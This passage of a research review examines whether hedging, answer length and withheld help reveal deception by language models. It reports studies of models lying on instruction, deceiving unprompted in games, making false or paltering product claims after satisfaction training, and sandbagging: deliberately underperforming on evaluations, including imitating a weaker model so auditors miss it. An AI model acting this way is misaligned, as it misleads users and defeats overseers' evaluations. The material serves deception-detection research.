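Φ(√*k* × Φ⁻¹(AUC)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.559, this gives 0.583 for two speeches, which is close to the observed figure, but only 0.601 for three. The change in players may account for the rest. So may a widening gap between wolves and villagers, since *r* for this category rose from 0.116 in the first round to 0.198 from the third round on. For hedging, the same formula implies that a detector would need about 170 speeches from one player to reach 0.64, and the game ends by the eighth day.

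### Other tests on the Werewolf speeches

Cui and colleagues also tested whether wording changes when the conversation stays the same. They took 200 points in the games where a villager was about to speak and had six models write the next speech under three sets of instructions. The model was either a villager speaking normally, a wolf speaking as a villager would, or a wolf trying to avoid suspicion. Compared with the villager version, hedging rose by 0.098 for the wolf speaking as a villager and by 0.065 for the wolf avoiding suspicion. Certainty rose more, by 0.164 and 0.178 respectively.

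This is better evidence than the games themselves that being a wolf affects hedging. The wolves' prompts didn't name their teammates, so that knowledge can't explain the difference. The villager's prompt also limited it to reasoning from public statements, which should, if anything, have made the villager sound less sure. But the wolves also had a different goal, and a model passing as a villager may exaggerate how villagers talk.

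The result for emotional intensification is much less secure because it depends on one word. When the researchers removed *tai* ("too") from the list of 13 expressions, the coefficient fell from +0.139 to +0.002. Removing any other expression left it between +0.134 and +0.146. The word often has little to do with emotion. One wolf called two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence. Another hedged with *bu tai zhichi* ("does not really support"), and the program counted it as emotional language. Cui and colleagues report no such test for the hedging list, so a single common word could account for that coefficient too.

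In the same study, three Chinese speakers who knew the game rated 392 speeches from 0 to 3 on six scales, without knowing the speakers' roles. After adjustment for model and length, wolves scored higher than villagers on excessive defensive explanation (+0.417), presenting themselves as trustworthy (+0.318), focusing on themselves (+0.256) and emotional emphasis (+0.190). These differences are less surprising because the researchers had kept these four scales partly for separating wolves from villagers in an earlier round of ratings by language models.

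Wolves used more words of certainty, but the raters found no clear difference in confident claims with little basis (−0.048, 95% interval −0.125 to 0.030). Counting "definitely" doesn't show whether a speaker has good grounds for saying it. None of the six scales measured hedging. The researchers tried a scale for avoiding the topic, which is closer to evasiveness, but dropped it after the earlier round because the average score was below 0.1 out of 3 and the two models' ratings agreed poorly.

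Language models acting as judges did better than the word lists. For each of 480 speeches, half of them by wolves, the judge saw two wolf speeches and two villager speeches by the same model from other games. Five judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time with these examples, and 52.9% to 60.8% without them. The judges read whole speeches, including the accusations and claims about roles, so their accuracy doesn't show that they relied on hedging or any other feature of style.

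Trained classifiers were more accurate still, but apparently because they recognised players' roles in the game rather than deception. One that used short sequences of text characters separated wolves, including the wolf king, from villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same method separated the seer, witch, hunter and guard from villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although all of these players are on the same side. The groups in each comparison are nearly equal in size, so guessing would give about 50%. Both figures may be too high because speeches from the same game could appear in both the training and test data.

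### Vague sources and confident lies

An answer can be vague without containing any of the usual hedges. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had two models write about five topics, including health and elections, using prompts that were either neutral or requested misinformation. They counted phrases such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months", none of which are on Hyland's list. These phrases appeared 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph in the requested misinformation and never in the neutral texts. The result fits the verifiability approach, because a reader can't ask unnamed "local officials" whether a claim is true.

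The evidence is limited, though. At most, the models were deceiving on instruction, and each model and topic had only 18 to 20 neutral texts and 27 to 34 of the others. The requested misinformation may not even have been false. Kanaan and colleagues had two people check 150 texts from their main collection, which came from other models. The checkers classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and 8 as misleading, and found none that was verifiably false. The vague phrases may therefore reflect the kind of article that the prompts produced. An honest writer with few facts might also use phrases like "some experts".

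Models that are trying to persuade someone can sound very confident. Liu and colleagues had people take a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a model or a person competing for a bonus. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders used about 40% more hedges per 100 words than the two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a person did.

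In one chat, Claude had to deny that Darwin's ship was the *Beagle*. It said that the ship was the *Endeavour* and that "people mix it up because darwin wrote about beagles in his research". The message expresses no doubt, but it contains one word from Hyland's list of hedges, the "about" in "wrote about beagles". One hedge in 41 words is a score of 2.4 per 100 words. The reported differences suggest averages of roughly 2.1 for people and 1.5 for Claude, so this confident lie would score higher than the average human message.

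Liu and colleagues pooled the truthful and deceptive chats in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether Claude hedged more when it was lying. The density of hedges also didn't predict whether quiz takers followed the persuader's advice, but words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did, so a persuasive model may use them whether or not its answer is true. A threshold for suspicious hedging based on human conversations would probably be too high for models like these.

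### Why honest models hedge

Speakers usually hedge because they aren't sure. Paige and colleagues cite experiments in which people expressed more doubt about trivia answers when they felt less sure of them, and a later test showed that these feelings were accurate. Listeners also interpreted the doubt correctly.

Hedging can also indicate that a language model is mistaken. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each with and without a key detail. They gave the models no reason to deceive. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Hedging is still a weak guide to error, since about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

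Using the wording to pick out wrong answers gave an AUC of 0.56, almost the same as the 0.566 implied by the difference in hedging that Candussio and colleagues found in the detective game. Hedging is therefore about as good a sign of an honest mistake in one experiment as it is of a deceptive role in the other. Before treating extra hedging as a sign of deception, researchers need to check that the deceptive chatbot didn't face harder questions or have less information.

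The chatbot's answer about damp could be honest or deceptive with the same hedge count. The phrase "may have had a problem" is equivocation if the agency's file records a flood in March, but it is accurate if the file contains only a complaint that nobody investigated.

Training a chatbot to hedge less would penalise honesty, because an honest chatbot would have to hide its doubts. A deceptive one could easily comply by replacing "may have had a problem" with "had no problem". If Sadi and colleagues had deleted every hedge from their models' answers, about 44% of the answers would still have been wrong, and readers would have lost one of the few clues to which ones.

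Training may already discourage hedging. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which is meant to score answers by how much people would prefer them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing them over incorrect ones by 22.6% on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty to the data used to train reward models, in which human raters tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty.

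This bias is at least partly fixable. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in the reward models' internal states that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher on questions where they could not.

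## Comparing the length of answers

The length of an answer is easier to measure than its hedging. A program only has to count the words, whereas counting hedges requires a list of words and a decision about what each one means. But the question, the model and its instructions all affect how long an answer is, so a difference in length is hard to attribute to deception.

The evidence on length is also mixed. In one comparison, deceptive answers were almost a fifth shorter than truthful answers to the same questions. In another, honest mistakes were longer than correct answers. Some models reason in hidden text before they answer, and they wrote more of this text when researchers told them to lie.

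### What to count

Researchers measure length in words or in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word or part of one, and 100 tokens of ordinary English are roughly 75 words. Words are safer for comparing models, because two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their answer, so researchers also have to choose whether to measure the length of the visible answer or of the hidden reasoning. These lengths can differ greatly. For example, a model could answer "No" after 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

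Comparing whole conversations instead of single answers can reverse a result. Suppose an honest chatbot explains the flood in one answer of 60 words, while an evasive one takes three answers of 30 words to admit it. The evasive chatbot writes half as much per answer but 50% more in total.

Limits on length can hide part of the difference between truthful and deceptive answers. Suppose the lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and truthful answers average 320 tokens while deceptive ones average 250. If researchers discard every answer over 384 tokens, they lose 26% of the truthful answers but only 9% of the deceptive ones. The averages fall to 276 and 232, so the gap shrinks from 70 tokens to 44. Cutting long answers off at a limit, as the Werewolf platform did, also shrinks the gap.

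A request to be concise has a similar effect if both speakers comply, but if only one does, the request creates a difference in length unrelated to honesty.

### Deceptive answers that were shorter

The best figures showing that lies are shorter than truthful answers come from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), in which Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained lie detectors on matched pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. The questions come from DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 invented situations introduced in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Each situation gives the model a job, some background facts and a question from a user. In the examples that Hollinsworth and colleagues print, one of the facts is sensitive, such as a data breach.

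The researchers had two Llama models answer each question both truthfully and deceptively. They usually prompted the deceptive answers with an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response", although 27% to 29% of those answers came without one. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each answer as truthful or deceptive, and the researchers kept only questions with one of each.

| Average tokens per answer | Truthful | Deceptive | Difference |
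|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 291 | 242 | −17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 274 | 222 | −19% |

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so harder questions can't explain the gap. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because the researchers discarded answers that had not finished within 384 tokens, which probably removed more truthful answers than deceptive ones. The deceptive chatbot in the detective game was also briefer, writing 6% fewer words. But averages don't show how often the shorter answer in a pair was the deceptive one.

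One pair suggests that truthful answers can be longer because they have bad news to report. A hotel manager asks an assistant for a summary of security incidents after hackers have stolen guests' data. The deceptive assistant says in 23 words that nothing has happened. The honest one takes about 160 words to describe the breach, recommend telling the people affected and offer further help. If nothing had happened and the deceptive assistant had to invent a breach, its answer might well have been longer than the honest one.

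The judge was also instructed to count leaving out important details as a form of deception, and to require a truthful answer to use the available facts "as fully as could reasonably be expected". Some answers may therefore have counted as deceptive partly because they were short.

In another example, the lie is about twice as long as the 59-word truthful answer. Hackers have broken into an Olympic training centre's systems, and a press assistant asks about an athlete's politics. The lie includes stage directions such as "(nervously chuckling)", so Llama seems to have been acting out a nervous human liar. A model that deceived without being asked to would have little reason to write like this, so the length of these performances is weak evidence of how long its lies would be.

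An older result agrees with the averages but is weak evidence. At a hackathon in 2024, Siddharth and Rakesh Bakkireddy tested whether they could detect deception by GPT-3.5-turbo from token counts and response times. They collected 1,200 responses to 300 prompts and found that the deceptive ones took longer to arrive, according to *Finding Deception in Language Models* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024). *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) adds that the deceptive responses had fewer tokens. Hidden reasoning cannot explain the delay, because GPT-3.5-turbo does none. Response times over the internet are also noisy because they depend on the network.

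### Mistakes that were longer

Honest mistakes, by contrast, can be longer than correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting hallucinations in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini identified the hallucinations by comparing the models' answers with reference answers. The hallucinated answers tended to be longer than the correct ones, and their length varied more.

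Answer length alone identified deceptive models surprisingly well, and some much more complicated methods did no better. The AUC for a single answer was between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the model and the questions. Averaging the length of ten answers to the same question raised the mean AUC from 0.671 to 0.721 for Llama and from 0.693 to 0.713 for Mistral.

The paper offers two explanations. A model may elaborate on a false claim to keep its answer coherent, and an early mistake may lead to others. But the researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations, which could account for part of the difference, because a refusal usually takes at least a sentence while the correct answer to a trivia question may be a single name. The models also often ignored a request to be brief, so the lengths could vary more.

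These results might suggest treating short answers as lies and long ones as mistakes. Whether this works depends on why the honest model is wrong. If the letting agency's chatbot doesn't know about a repair, it may guess and then elaborate on the guess. The rule will then separate its long mistakes from a short, deceptive denial of the flood. But if the agency's file omits the flood, an honest chatbot will give the same short denial as a deceptive one, and the rule would classify both answers as lies.

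The rule could also miss lies. If the tenant asks which month the flood was in, the truthful answer is one word, but a liar might have to explain that there was no flood, only a leaking washing machine that the owner fixed the same day. The lie would then be longer than the truth, as would a rambling mistake.

### Hidden reasoning that was longer

People take longer to respond when they lie. Psychologists attribute this to the effort of holding back the truth and choosing something else to say. A standard language model has no comparable way to put more effort into a lie, but a reasoning model can reason for longer before it answers. Morales and colleagues tested whether reasoning models do this when they lie.

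The researchers gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions asked the model to apply a rule, some asked about facts such as how most people define fraud, and others asked what someone should do. The system prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for the truth. The researchers analysed 11 to 20 answers to each question in each role. They left out answers that didn't fit the role, such as the roughly 3% of answers in which a supposed liar chose the correct option.

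| Model | Reasoning when lying (truthful = 1) | Reasoning when indifferent (truthful = 1) | Correct answers when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.11 | 1.10 | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.04 | 2.07 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.13 | 4.05 | 41.2% |

These ratios compare geometric means, which are less affected by a few very long stretches of reasoning than ordinary averages are. All three models reasoned more when lying than when telling the truth. The difference was smallest for Gemma, which showed no clear difference on factual questions. However, Gemma's ratios exclude the answers it gave without reasoning, which made up 28.4% of its answers as a truth-teller and 5.8% of its answers as a liar.

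The reasoning sometimes resembled the psychologists' account. GPT-OSS identified the correct answer, ruled it out because it was playing a liar, and chose another. Qwen sometimes looked for the most plausible-sounding wrong answer. Morales and colleagues present these as anecdotes, since they didn't count how often each pattern occurred.

The indifferent role is a problem for the analogy with human effort. Morales and colleagues expected it to need the least reasoning, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out or hold it back. But all three models reasoned more in this role than when truthful, and Qwen reasoned more than when lying. GPT-OSS reasoned as much as when lying even though it gave the correct answer about three-quarters of the time, so its extra reasoning is hard to explain by falsehood.

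A simpler explanation is that models need more reasoning to work out how to play an unusual role. Some of Qwen's reasoning was about what the role required and whether the instruction to lie was a safety test. The indifferent role was also a flawed control because the researchers told the models to "think carefully" in every condition, which conflicts with not caring about the answer. A better control might tell the model to find the correct option and then answer with the next letter. The model would have to hold back the correct answer without pretending to believe a false one. If it used as many reasoning tokens as a model told to lie, the extra tokens would not be specific to lying.

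Some evidence comes from models that nobody told to lie. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had models choose between two options and then send a message to another player, who chose next. In the competitive version, the model scored only if both players picked the same option, and the other player scored only if they differed, so the model could gain by misrepresenting its choice. The study's four reasoning models wrote longer reasoning when their message contradicted their choice.

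This makes it less likely that the instruction to play a liar explains everything. But Taylor and Bergen looked at reasoning length only after seeing their other results, and longer reasoning could be a cause of deception rather than an effect. A model that happens to reason for longer may be more likely to notice that it would gain from sending a false message.

These studies don't show whether longer hidden reasoning comes with shorter visible answers. In the experiment by Morales and colleagues, every visible answer was a single letter, so its length could not vary. Taylor and Bergen's models wrote free-form messages, but the comparison covered only the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured visible answers but did not study reasoning models. Researchers could settle the question by recording the length of both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer for each open-ended response.

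The number of reasoning tokens could still be useful, because some developers reveal it while hiding the reasoning. OpenAI does this for customers who use its models through their own software. But Morales and colleagues have so far compared only groups of answers, and did not test whether the count can identify an individual lie. A hard question can also make an honest model reason for longer.

### Why each speaker needs its own baseline

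Suppose two letting agencies use different chatbots, A and B. Both write 15% less when they lie, but B is wordier to begin with:

| Words per answer | Honest average | Lying average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 68 | 20 |
| Chatbot B | 140 | 119 | 35 |

When both models are honest, their average answer lengths differ by 60 words, while lying changes A's average by 12 words and B's by 21. If lengths follow a normal distribution, a rule that treats every answer under 100 words as a lie would wrongly flag 84% of A's honest answers and catch only 29% of B's lies. If A were honest and B were lying, treating the shorter answer as the lie would be worse than guessing, because it would pick A's answer 83% of the time.

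The solution is to compare each answer with the same chatbot's honest answers:

*z* = (length − honest average) / standard deviation.

An answer of 110 words has a *z* of +1.5 if it comes from A and −0.86 if it comes from B, so it is long for A and short for B. Lies from either chatbot have an average *z* of −0.6, so the AUC is Φ(0.6/√2), or 0.66, for both. Length is still a weak cue, but a chatbot no longer looks dishonest just because it is concise.

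The baseline has to come from similar questions under the same instructions. An honest chatbot will write less about whether a flat has parking than about how the owner repaired the floor. Morales and colleagues allowed for this by giving each question its own starting level in their statistical model. Hollinsworth and colleagues' pairs do much the same by holding both the model and the question fixed.

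A developer can build a baseline by asking a chatbot many questions in a setting where it has no reason to lie, but a prospective tenant usually can't do this and may not know which model the agency uses.

Further training can also make a baseline out of date. In July 2026 the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection contest whose organisers had retrained models to vary the wordiness and style of their lies. Some told terse lies and others told comical ones. If training can change the length of a model's lies, it could presumably also make them as long as its honest answers, and then even a good baseline would not help.

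## Measuring how much help each answer gives

The length of an answer doesn't show how much a listener learns from it. "Yes, in March" can settle a question that a 200-word reply leaves open. Candussio and colleagues described part of their deceptive chatbot's signature as "differential helpfulness", which concerns usable information. They never scored it, but raters could, and their scores might help identify evasive answers that contain no hedges and are as long as honest ones.

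The term "withheld help" overstates the evidence that deceptive models hold back help. The largest study of vague language in a game of deception relied on automatic labels that may not be informative, and some deceivers are more forthcoming than honest speakers.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A fair comparison needs two answers to the same question. They can come from two chatbots or from one model in two conditions, such as a letting agency's chatbot with and without a target for signing tenants. Using one model is cleaner because its own honest answers serve as the baseline. In either case, the same facts must be available for both answers.

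If *hᵢ* is the honest speaker's score on question *i* and *dᵢ* is the deceptive speaker's, the average difference over *n* questions is

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*hᵢ* − *dᵢ*).

A positive *D* means that the deceiver gave less help. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so difficulty mostly cancels out.

The transcripts of the detective game already contain suitable pairs of answers. To find players who asked both chatbots the same thing, Candussio and colleagues split each question into pairs of neighbouring words and counted two questions as similar if they shared more than 30% of these word pairs. Raters could score the answers to those matched questions without a new experiment.

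### A scoring sheet

Information manipulation theory describes four ways people mislead others: leaving information out, falsifying it, changing the subject, or obscuring the meaning. *DECOR* (2026) uses this theory to audit language models automatically. A rater needs to know the facts to recognise a falsehood, but can often tell from the question and answer alone that a reply is off topic.

Suppose the tenant asks two chatbots, "Why did the owner replace the floor?" Chatbot A replies: "A flood in March ruined the old boards, and Harlow Flooring laid new ones in April. I can't say what it cost, because the owner keeps that private." Chatbot B replies: "Harlow Flooring laid the new floor in April. It is solid oak and comes with a ten-year guarantee. Will you be bringing any cats or dogs with you?"

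| Item | Scale | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 0 = no, 1 = partly, 2 = fully | 2 | 0 |
| Checkable specifics (names, dates, events and so on) | Count | 4 | 4 |
| Specifics that help to answer the question | Count | 2 | 0 |
| Changed the subject | Yes or no | No | Yes |
| Returned a question | Yes or no | No | Yes |
| Explained what it left out | Yes, no, or nothing left out | Yes | No |

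Both replies have 28 words and no hedges, so of the cues from the earlier tests, only B's question mark would separate them. A simple count of specifics would not. B gives many facts that the tenant could check, and all of them may be true, but none explains why the old floor had to be removed. Reporting the items separately is better than adding them up, because in a total B's irrelevant facts would offset the missing answer.

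Researchers who have the agency's file can also check each answer against the facts in it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, represent a situation as a list of facts and classify each as told truthfully, falsified or omitted. If the file lists the flood, the new floor and its cost, A tells two of the three facts and omits one, while B tells one and omits two. This method also catches the omission of facts that nobody asked about, which a rater without the file would miss.

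### Checking that raters agree

Raters should not know which chatbot is deceptive, or they may see evasion because they expect it. Researchers can remove the chatbots' names, shuffle the replies and show each one with only its question. Showing both replies side by side would tempt raters to guess which chatbot is lying and give it a lower score.

At least two people should score the same replies independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because raters who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

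κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each decide that 20 of 100 replies changed the subject, and 12 replies are on both lists. They also agree that 72 replies did not change the subject, so their observed agreement is 84%. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

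Research on politicians suggests which items would be reliable. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) collected 3,574 questions to five Romanian presidents, along with their answers. Three raters gave each answer one of nine labels, such as explicit, partial, too general, deflection, claimed ignorance or a request for clarification. Before rating, they took a quiz on difficult cases and practised on worked examples. During the five weeks of rating, they met an expert three times to settle disagreements.

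On the 296 answers that all three raters labelled, κ was 0.68 overall. It was 1.00 for requests for clarification, 0.88 for claimed ignorance and 0.86 for explicit answers, but only 0.46 for answers that were too general and 0.36 for deflection. The perfect score is based on very few cases, since requests for clarification, claims of ignorance and refusals together made up only about 21 of the answers. Deflection is hard to label because, as *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) defines it, the answer starts on topic and then makes a different point. Raters of chatbots would therefore probably agree on whether a reply answered with a question, but much less on whether it changed the subject.

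A program that only counts words is a poor substitute for these raters. On the nine labels, a classifier based on word frequencies had a macro-F1 score of 0.31 out of 1, and the best language model scored 0.68. Macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

### Vague language in *Among Us*

Milkowski and Weninger's study of *Among Us* is the largest attempt so far to classify how models mislead each other in conversation. They ran 100 games in each of 11 configurations, with four to eight players. The players chose their moves from a menu and spoke only in meetings, held when someone reported a body or called an emergency. Everyone still in the game could speak three times before the vote. The impostors won if they equalled the crewmates in number, and the crewmates could win by finishing their tasks.

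Gemini labelled each remark in two ways, one of which described what the remark did. A directive tries to get others to act ("Let's all check Electrical next"), while a representative commits the speaker to a claim ("I saw Red in Storage right before the report"). Representatives are the remarks most likely to contain facts that others can use. They made up 1.7% of impostors' remarks and 0.5% of crewmates', whereas if impostors were withholding help, we would expect their share to be lower than crewmates'.

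However, these labels look unreliable. Gemini classified 98% of all remarks as directives. If it had done so in each of its three runs, at least 94% of the remarks would have received the same label every time. Only 40.9% did, so at least one run must have been very different from the others.

The other set of labels described how a remark misled:

| Type | Share of labels | Correlation with ejections | Odds ratio for winning |
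|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 0.57 | 1.00 (*p* = 0.82) |
| Falsification | 2.2% | 0.11 | 0.82 (*p* = 0.33) |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 0.09 | 0.96 (*p* = 0.91) |

The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of winning change with each additional remark of that type, so 1.00 means no change. None of the three types predicted who won. The mix of types was also similar in wins and losses. Equivocation made up 93.4% of the labels in games the crewmates won and 90.5% in games they lost (*p* = 0.22).

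Milkowski and Weninger think equivocation correlates with ejections because impostors become more evasive under suspicion. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections contain more talk. Each ejection requires a meeting, and a meeting of six players can produce 18 remarks. If nine in ten remarks count as equivocation, the number of equivocations will rise with the number of ejections even if nobody becomes vaguer. The share of remarks in each meeting that equivocate would be a better test.

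The lack of any effect on winning is also hard to interpret. When almost every remark has the same label, counting equivocations is nearly the same as counting remarks, so the count is a weak test of whether vagueness helps.

The main doubt is what "equivocation" means here. The study's list of labels has no option for a remark that is not deceptive, so a harmless but vague remark had to be labelled equivocation. Two people labelled a sample of 50 remarks and agreed on 73%. If each had used the labels in the same proportions as Gemini did overall, they would have agreed on about 84% by chance (0.912² + 0.022² + 0.007² + 0.060²). So either the sample had a more even mix of labels than the full data, or the two people used the equivocation label less often than Gemini did. Gemini gave 87.2% of remarks the same label in all three runs, which shows that its labels are repeatable but not that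 they are correct.

### Does training against falsehood make models vague?

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, makes models prefer vagueness to outright falsehood. Their games could not test this. Llama 3.2, the only model in the study, may have been vague because it kept poor track of the game.

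Training a model to satisfy users can make it say false things more often. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants before and after such training. The user wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled whether the cheapest product had it. When the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it made the same claim in 20.9% of cases before and 84.5% afterwards. Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some cases" became more common along with these claims.

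Liang and colleagues, however, rewarded satisfaction rather than truth. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models directly to avoid false claims. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a checking model found nothing in it that contradicted a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3 8B this way cut the average number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), while the number of wrong claims fell by about 16.

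The model did become vague when Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the percentage of claims that the documents supported. It learned to write general statements that were trivially true, and its score on a test of overall answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward also led to short, uninformative answers when the researchers let the model drift too far from its original behaviour.

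Training against falsehood can therefore make a model vague, but only if vague answers are an easy way to earn the reward. These models had no reason to mislead anyone, so the explanation for *Among Us* remains untested. Researchers could test it by having one model play the same games before and after such training, and comparing how often it lies outright as an impostor.

### Honest reasons for an unhelpful reply

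Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the floor with "I'm afraid I can't help with that." It may be hiding the flood. But the file may not include the reason for the work, or the owner may have asked the agency to keep that reason private. The agency may forbid its chatbot to discuss repairs, or the chatbot may be cautious about a subject that could lead to a legal claim. It may also not elaborate because it was told to answer in one sentence.

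Not knowing the answer is a particularly good reason to be unhelpful. After Chen and colleagues trained their model, it answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of one set of factual questions. When it gave an answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%. Each "I don't know" would get no points for specifics on the scoring sheet, even though the model had become more honest. Ștefan and Nisioi's raters agreed well on whether a speaker had claimed ignorance, but their agreement doesn't show whether the claim was true. To find out whether a chatbot really doesn't know, researchers have to check what information it had.

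Privacy can also be an honest reason for leaving something out, but it can lead to deception. *Trilemma* (2026) studied models acting for an employee under instructions about confidentiality. In 20 cases, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that a claim was false, and in 18 of them it argued away the doubt and then sent the claim. Adding an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf did not resolve the conflict. An explanation for an omission can therefore be false, even though it counts in A's favour on the scoring sheet.

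If both speakers have the same information, policies and limits on length, these causes should lower both scores and largely cancel out in *D*. Researchers can also ask about something the deceiver has no reason to hide, such as parking. Suppose the honest chatbot averages 2.0 relevant specifics about the floor and 2.1 about parking, while the deceptive one averages 0.8 and 1.9. The gap is 1.2 for the floor and 0.2 for parking, so the deceiver withholds, on average, one extra specific on the sensitive subject, whereas general caution or terseness would have affected both subjects.

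### Deceivers who are too helpful

A deceiver can also give too much help. Cui and colleagues' raters found more excessive defensive explanation in wolves' speeches than in villagers'. In Ștefan and Nisioi's data, politicians' answers that deflected, stayed general or gave only part of the information tended to be substantially longer than direct ones.

Extra detail can be misleading even when all of it is true. *JANUS* (2026) draws on research into paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Chatbot B does this when it praises the new oak floor. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, paltering became more common after training, and the estimated harm to users, who chose worse products, nearly doubled. Vague qualifiers no longer clearly harmed users. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Users' ratings of how helpful a chatbot was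 could therefore favor a deceptive one.

I would put less weight on the exact figures for paltering than on those for false claims about products. A language model judged both, but a claim about a feature can be checked against the product's real features, whereas paltering is a matter of interpretation. When Liang and colleagues had people label answers for paltering and other kinds of misleading language, agreement between the labelers was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was between 0.03 and 0.18).

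A deceiver can also hide the truth among other explanations. B might say that the old boards were damaged by a leaking washing machine, winter condensation and a previous tenant's dog, as well as "a little water in March". In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), an LLM judge marks a reply as misdirection if it presents innocent causes as the main explanation or as equally good ones, even if the speaker also admits the real cause. But the judge already has information about the hidden wrongdoing. A rater without it would probably give B full marks for thoroughness.

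Differential helpfulness can go in either direction, so researchers should decide which direction would count as evidence of deception before they look at the scores.

### Sandbagging

Sometimes there is no honest speaker to compare with. When a developer tests whether a new model can do something dangerous, it may answer poorly because it is incapable or because it is holding back. Holding back is called sandbagging, a term van der Weij and colleagues used in 2024 for strategic underperformance on an evaluation. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), they showed that leading models could underperform selectively when told to.

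Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss or other impairments, and it doesn't require honest answers for comparison. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. A guesser would score 15 or less only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour options in particular positions rather than avoid the right answers, and this test is not designed to catch that.

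Asking the model directly doesn't work well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely incriminated itself on three of them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six.

Experts can fail to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading a model's answers, even when they have plenty of time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging models. The auditors had 160 person-hours and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and were confident that one of the sandbagging models was the only model fit for release.

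This was a single game with five models, and the rules encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their confidence. In an easier practice game, they had found one of the two sandbaggers from its transcripts and raised no false alarms. But in the main game, the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, including its mistakes. That was also the only model the auditors knew to be honest, so comparing the sandbaggers' answers with its answers made them look normal. The team that trained the sandbaggers could show that they were holding back by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without a password that restored its full ability. The auditors could not make this comparison.

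## From cue scores to a verdict: error rates and base rates

Hedging, length and helpfulness each separate deceptive answers from honest ones only weakly, so a detector has to combine several cues into one score and then turn that score into a verdict. In the detective game, Candussio and colleagues' regression picked the deceiver from a pair of chatbots 75.6% of the time. With only one chatbot to judge, similar cues would give the right verdict about 69% of the time. If 1% of conversations were deceptive, about 98% of those flagged by a detector with that accuracy would be honest.

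### Combining the cues

Logistic regression combines cues by multiplying the odds, for each cue, by *e* raised to the power of the cue's weight times its value. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

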